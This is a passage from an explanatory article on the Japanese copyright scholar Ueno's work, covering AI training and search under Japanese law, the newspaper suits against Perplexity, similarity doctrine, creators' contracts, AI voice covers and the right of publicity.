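In July 2024 the Agency published a checklist for applying the guidance. In it, the Agency told rights holders that they could legally prevent unauthorised training on their online works by making sure that an AI dataset containing them was on sale. Ueno objected that this could mislead people, because under the guidance the owner still can't use the copyright in the individual works to stop the training. If the illustrator in the example put pictures into such a dataset, the firm could still copy them from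 the web, as long as it did not reproduce the dataset as a whole.

### AI search and the newspaper lawsuits

Some AI services search the web for each question and write an answer from the pages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The answer may show readers parts of those pages, so Article 30-4 may not apply. Under the General Understanding, Article 47-5 may still permit such answers. Ueno agrees, and compares them to a medical service that shows parts of the sources behind a recommended treatment. The quoted material must be minor, and showing it must be incidental to providing the results. Ueno expects the scope of Article 47-5 to become a major issue in Japan.

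The first court cases are about this kind of service. Major Japanese newspapers announced lawsuits against an American AI company in August 2025, according to Tosaki, Tajima and Komiya (2026) in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*. Chambers identifies the company as Perplexity and the plaintiffs as the Yomiuri group and, in a joint suit, the Asahi and Nikkei. The newspapers say that Perplexity used paywalled articles and ignored robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages of a website to avoid. A robots.txt file does not by itself stop Article 30-4 from applying, but it may help show that a publisher was protecting a market for a database.

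The suits were still pending in September 2026, and Chambers expects them to be the first real test of the proviso. The newspapers may win without relying on the proviso. In 2005 the Intellectual Property High Court held that news headlines had no copyright, but still awarded damages against a company that had repeatedly copied them for profit. A ruling on newspapers and AI search may not settle whether a firm can train on one illustrator's style. In his English article, Ueno doesn't discuss the suits, which began after he wrote the original.

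### Output that resembles a training work

Ueno's defence of free training depends on owners having a workable claim against infringing output. Dependence is the harder requirement to apply, since the user may not know the work that the output resembles. Under the General Understanding, courts would generally presume dependence if that work was in the training data. The user can rebut the presumption by showing that the system is technically unable to output the original expression of its training works.

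In March 2017, an official report set out arguments for and against treating training alone as enough for dependence. If it were enough, users could infringe without any way of knowing it, but if it were never enough, people could escape liability by using AI or pretending to have used it. Okumura would find dependence only if the model retains the work's expression and not just its ideas. Echi rejects that distinction, arguing that turning a picture into numbers changes its form but the model is still based on it. To limit liability, Echi would have courts apply the similarity requirement strictly or restrict injunctions. Ueno accepts that a presumption of dependence may be unavoidable, but worries about the legal risk for users and thinks the conditions for rebutting the presumption need more work.

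Most users cannot see what a model was trained on, so they will find the presumption hard to rebut. The Principles-Code, which the Cabinet Office published in August 2026, may help a little. Under the code, users can ask an AI company whether it trained on a particular work, and owners who are preparing a lawsuit can ask whether their works are in the data. The code isn't binding, and companies that accept it may depart from a principle if they explain why. Sekiguchi (2026), in *Japan's AI copyright bargain*, similarly describes the government's wider strategy as leaving training largely protected while increasing the pressure on companies to be open about it. The General Understanding of March 2024 was still the main guidance on Article 30-4 in September 2026.

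## What has Ueno argued about similarity, creators' contracts and the copying of voices?

In June 2012, Ueno gave the Tokyo Bar Association a lecture on what a copyright owner must prove against a suspected copy. The journal *Patent* printed the lecture, *著作権法における侵害要件の再構成* ("Reconstructing the Requirements for Infringement in Copyright Law"), later that year. Ueno told the lawyers that a phrase they regularly used didn't fit the Copyright Act.

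Suppose a firm sells mugs with a drawing much like an illustrator's. The illustrator's lawyer would often plead that the firm's drawing is a "reproduction or adaptation" (複製又は翻案) of the original, and a judge who agreed would use the same phrase. The lawyer and the judge mean that the two drawings are similar, but the phrase means something else in the Copyright Act.

### The song "Kinenju"

Under Japan's old Copyright Act, "reproduction" covered every use of a work, even singing a song in public. The current Act of 1970 split this right into many and limited "reproduction" to fixing a work in tangible form, for example by printing or recording it. But courts still defined reproduction using a 1978 Supreme Court judgment about the song "One Rainy Night in Tokyo", which had applied the old Act.

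"Adaptation" is also narrower than lawyers assume. Article 27 lists it beside translation, musical arrangement and the transformation of artworks, so it is unclear whether a contract that assigns "the right of adaptation" includes translation rights. All four acts end once the new version exists. Article 28 gives the original author rights over the printing, broadcasting or sale of that version.

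The litigation over the song "Kinenju" shows the difference. A music publisher and others complained that the song copied an earlier one. They first claimed reproduction and lost, then claimed adaptation on appeal. In 2002 the Tokyo High Court noted that the correct term for music was arrangement, and held that the composer of "Kinenju" had arranged the earlier song. Ueno agrees with this part. But the court also counted fees for recordings, publication and broadcasts as losses from the arrangement, although these were uses of the finished song. In a related case about Fuji Television in 2003, the Tokyo District Court held that claims over broadcasts and recordings had to rest on Article 28.

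Ueno concedes that the mistake probably didn't change the result in the cases he criticises, but it could when different people own the rights. JASRAC, a Japanese society that manages music copyright, takes over its members' Article 28 rights, while the arrangement right is thought to stay with the composer. If a court awarded broadcasting fees for unlawful arrangement, the money could therefore go to the wrong party.

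### What similarity measures

Many lawyers distinguish reproduction from adaptation by degree, treating close copies as reproduction and looser ones as adaptation. Ueno taught this for two or three years before deciding that it was wrong. He argues that the distinction depends on whether the second person added anything creative. Someone who cuts away nine-tenths of a painting changes it greatly but creates nothing, so printing the rest is plain reproduction. Marcel Duchamp's moustache on the Mona Lisa is a tiny change, but if it is creative, it counts as a transformation. In either case, the result infringes a work still in copyright only if that work's creative expression survives in it.

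Ueno therefore separates the defendant's act, such as printing or performing, from the requirements of similarity and dependence. A band that plays a tune unlike the plaintiff's is still performing, but it is not performing the plaintiff's work. He applies both requirements to all of an author's rights, including moral rights, and finds a basis for the requirements in the Act's wording, which gives authors rights over *their* works.

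He thinks most of this follows from the text of the Act, but admits that one point is open to debate. In the Esashi Oiwake case of 2001, the Supreme Court asked whether people could directly perceive the "essential characteristics" of the earlier work's expression in the later one. On Ueno's reading, any shared creative expression meets this test. Others, including Makiko Takabe, compare the works as a whole, so a borrowed part may not infringe if it has faded into a much richer new work.

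A collage containing a recognisable photograph could thus be lawful under Takabe's approach, but under Ueno's it would infringe unless an exception applied. Japan's lack of a parody exception is therefore more serious on his view. Ueno explains the word "essential" as coming from the 1980 parody judgment, which applied the old Act, under which a work was not yet defined as creative expression. This explanation is plausible but not conclusive, because the Supreme Court used the word again in 2001 under the current Act.

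Ueno estimated that about a fifth of the lawyers who hear this argument never understand it, and another fifth find it too obvious to need a lecture. He hoped that in 15 or 20 years people would wonder why anyone had said "reproduction or adaptation".

### Tokyo is stricter than Osaka

In the lecture, Ueno explained what similarity means but not how judges find it in practice. From 2016 to March 2020 he had a grant to study that. He collected Japanese judgments from the Meiji era onwards and travelled abroad, including the year in Munich, for cases and interviews.

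In the final report on the project, Ueno finds that older Japanese judgments accepted similarity more readily than recent ones, and that the Osaka District Court accepts it more readily than the Tokyo District Court. His impression was that courts in Europe and the United States were also more generous to copyright owners than recent Tokyo judgments. The report gives no case counts. Some of the difference could come from the kinds of dispute that reach each court.

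German courts had sometimes dealt with parody by denying similarity, relying partly on a provision on free use. A July 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice put that provision in doubt.

The project also led Ueno to reconsider whether a work's fame, or the public's confusion about its source, should affect similarity. Trade mark and unfair competition lawyers consider these facts, but copyright scholars have usually excluded them. Ueno suggests that copyright law shouldn't ignore them, partly because most people would find it natural to protect a famous work more broadly. He calls the idea somewhat radical. It also fits poorly with the 2012 lecture, because a drawing doesn't gain creative expression by becoming famous.

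In July 2021 Ueno and Tetsuo Maeda published a casebook on similarity in visual art, *〈ケース研究〉著作物の類似性判断*. According to Waseda University, it grew out of a survey of Japanese judgments and a comparison mainly with German law.

### Paying the person who made the work

An author who has sold the copyright gains little from a clear test of infringement. *Grey zone in copyright law* (2017), a Waseda University article based on Ueno's views, describes Japanese copyright as "all-or-nothing": owners can either forbid a use or have no claim. The article mentions a right to payment as an alternative, which would let people use works more freely while owners still earned something. But the payment may go to a publisher instead of the author.

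From 2021 to 2024 Ueno studied the rules that protect authors and performers in their contracts. The main model was the EU's copyright directive of 2019. For a novelist who sells the rights to a book, it works roughly like this:

- The pay must be appropriate and proportionate (Article 18).
- The novelist can find out how the book is being used and what it earns (Article 19).
- If the agreed pay turns out to be very low compared with the revenue, the novelist can claim more (Article 20).
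- If the publisher never uses the rights, the novelist can take them back (Article 22).

Germany and France implemented the directive through amendments in 2021, which Ueno also examined. Japan's Act has almost no such rules. Ueno found in its drafting records that a government subcommittee had at first proposed some for publishing contracts, including a duty to pay, royalties, and reports on the numbers of copies printed and sold. These proposals were dropped in later deliberations.

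The obvious objection is freedom of contract, which the NII database lists among the project's keywords. A publisher that must pay more for a bestseller still bears the loss on books that fail, so it may offer new authors less at the start. From September 2021 to July 2022, Ueno sat on an Agency for Cultural Affairs panel on fair contracts in the arts. In 2023 he published articles on contract rules in Japanese copyright law and on fair remuneration and revocation. In a later summary for Waseda, he writes that public awareness of the subject has grown, mainly through his own research, and points to the Agency's support for creators.

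Ueno gave a talk titled "A Creator-Oriented Copyright System" (クリエイタ指向の著作権制度) to Japan's Copyright Law Association in May 2025. The KDDI Foundation had awarded a grant that January for a book of the same title. In Waseda's summaries of the underlying research, from 2021 and 2022, Ueno traces how the idea of the author developed in British, American, German and French law, and criticises the unusual form it took in Japan. He doesn't propose a particular reform in the summaries.

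This interest in creators is compatible with his defence of AI training, since contract rules affect only how owners and creators divide the money. Such rules wouldn't help an illustrator who still owns the copyright and loses commissions to an AI model.

### AI covers and the right of publicity

An AI cover is a recording in which a model trained on a singer's voice is used to generate a performance of a song the singer never recorded. Copyright protects the song, and related rights protect existing recordings, but neither protects the sound of a voice, so the singer may have no copyright claim against the finished cover.

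The singer's best claim is probably the right of publicity, which protects the commercial appeal of a person's identity. No Japanese statute sets it out, but the Supreme Court recognised it in 2012 in a case brought by the singing duo Pink Lady, who sued a weekly magazine for using their photographs in an article about dieting. Mendis, Ducato and Ueno (2025), in *Deepfake technology and the law*, explain that the duo lost because the right covers only uses that mainly exploit a person's appeal to customers. Under that test, selling an album in a famous singer's cloned voice would probably infringe the right, but a satirical sketch is a harder case.

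Ueno and two other scholars, Satoshi Narihara and Kunifumi Saito, identified the lack of protection after death as one of the main gaps. The right can't pass to anyone else, so a dead singer's family can't use it to stop new songs in the singer's voice. Chinese law gives relatives some protection and expressly covers voices. The Beijing Internet Court has ruled for a voice actor whose timbre was recognisable in an AI-generated voice.

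Mendis and colleagues report that Japan considered changing its unfair competition law to deal with the problem but decided against it in 2025. The Justice Ministry then set up a panel on how existing law applies. Yoshiyuki Tamura chaired it, and Ueno's co-editor Koji Okumura was a member. The minutes of the first meeting, held in April 2026, do not list Ueno as a member.

According to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel OKs Protection of Right of Voice* (2026), the panel's August report treats voices the same way as portraits, and no Japanese court had yet ruled on a right of voice. The ministry wants lawyers and companies to use the report as guidance. The government's 2026 intellectual property plan, which the Justice Ministry quotes in its summary, leaves open whether new legislation is needed. Guidance on existing law can hardly create a right for a dead singer's family, so such a right probably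 needs legislation.

Ueno has a research grant on portraits and voices in the age of AI that runs from April 2025 to March 2029. A smaller grant for an international comparison and a new legislative proposal ended in March 2026. He spoke about the right of publicity and AI covers in Aberdeen in April 2025, and his homepage lists a talk on the same subject for 1 September 2026, at a summer school run with the World Intellectual Property Organization.

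### A mural in London and a mural in Tokyo

Ueno's joint work with Dinusha Mendis of Bournemouth University began with virtual worlds. In *Mind the (Virtual) Gap*, Mendis and Ueno (2025) ask whether a designer may recreate a real street online without permission from whoever owns the copyright in its buildings and art.

The British exception covers buildings, sculptures and works of artistic craftsmanship, but not paintings, so the designer of a virtual London would have to leave out a mural on an outside wall or license it. Japan's Article 46 covers any artistic work whose original is permanently outdoors. It forbids some uses, such as selling copies, but only physical objects count as copies. A designer could therefore put a Tokyo mural, or the statue of the dog Hachiko in Shibuya, into a virtual city and even charge for digital images of it.

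The Japanese exception has gaps too. It doesn't cover art inside a station, photographs on billboards or mass-produced pictures of cartoon characters. The government's 1966 draft did not limit the exception to outdoor art, and Mendis and Ueno want Japan to review that limit. They also think Britain could learn from Japan's broader wording. The two turned the research into a manga drawn by members of Waseda's manga club.

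In the 2012 lecture, Ueno traces the phrase "content and form" in the Supreme Court's old definition of reproduction to German theory. German scholars had given up the distinction decades earlier, partly because protecting "content" suggests protecting ideas, but Japanese courts were still repeating it. Ueno also argues for reconsidering Article 27 because German law generally doesn't forbid merely making an adaptation, but he thinks Japanese lawyers must apply the article as written until the Diet amends it.

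In 2023 Ueno published a two-page piece in *GRUR International*, "The Internationality of Legal Academia". His own work has also become more international. RCLIP, the Waseda centre he helps direct, has held copyright meetings with Columbia University and the University of Hong Kong, and a roundtable on deepfakes with Bournemouth and Aberdeen. Ueno lectured on Japanese similarity law at Zhejiang University in China in October 2024, and he is scheduled to speak in Munich in November 2026 on liability for other people's infringements.

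When the similarity project ended, Ueno was planning a book in English in which scholars from many countries would decide the same hypothetical cases, each under their own country's law. Comparing their decisions could test his impression that Tokyo's judges are unusually strict.
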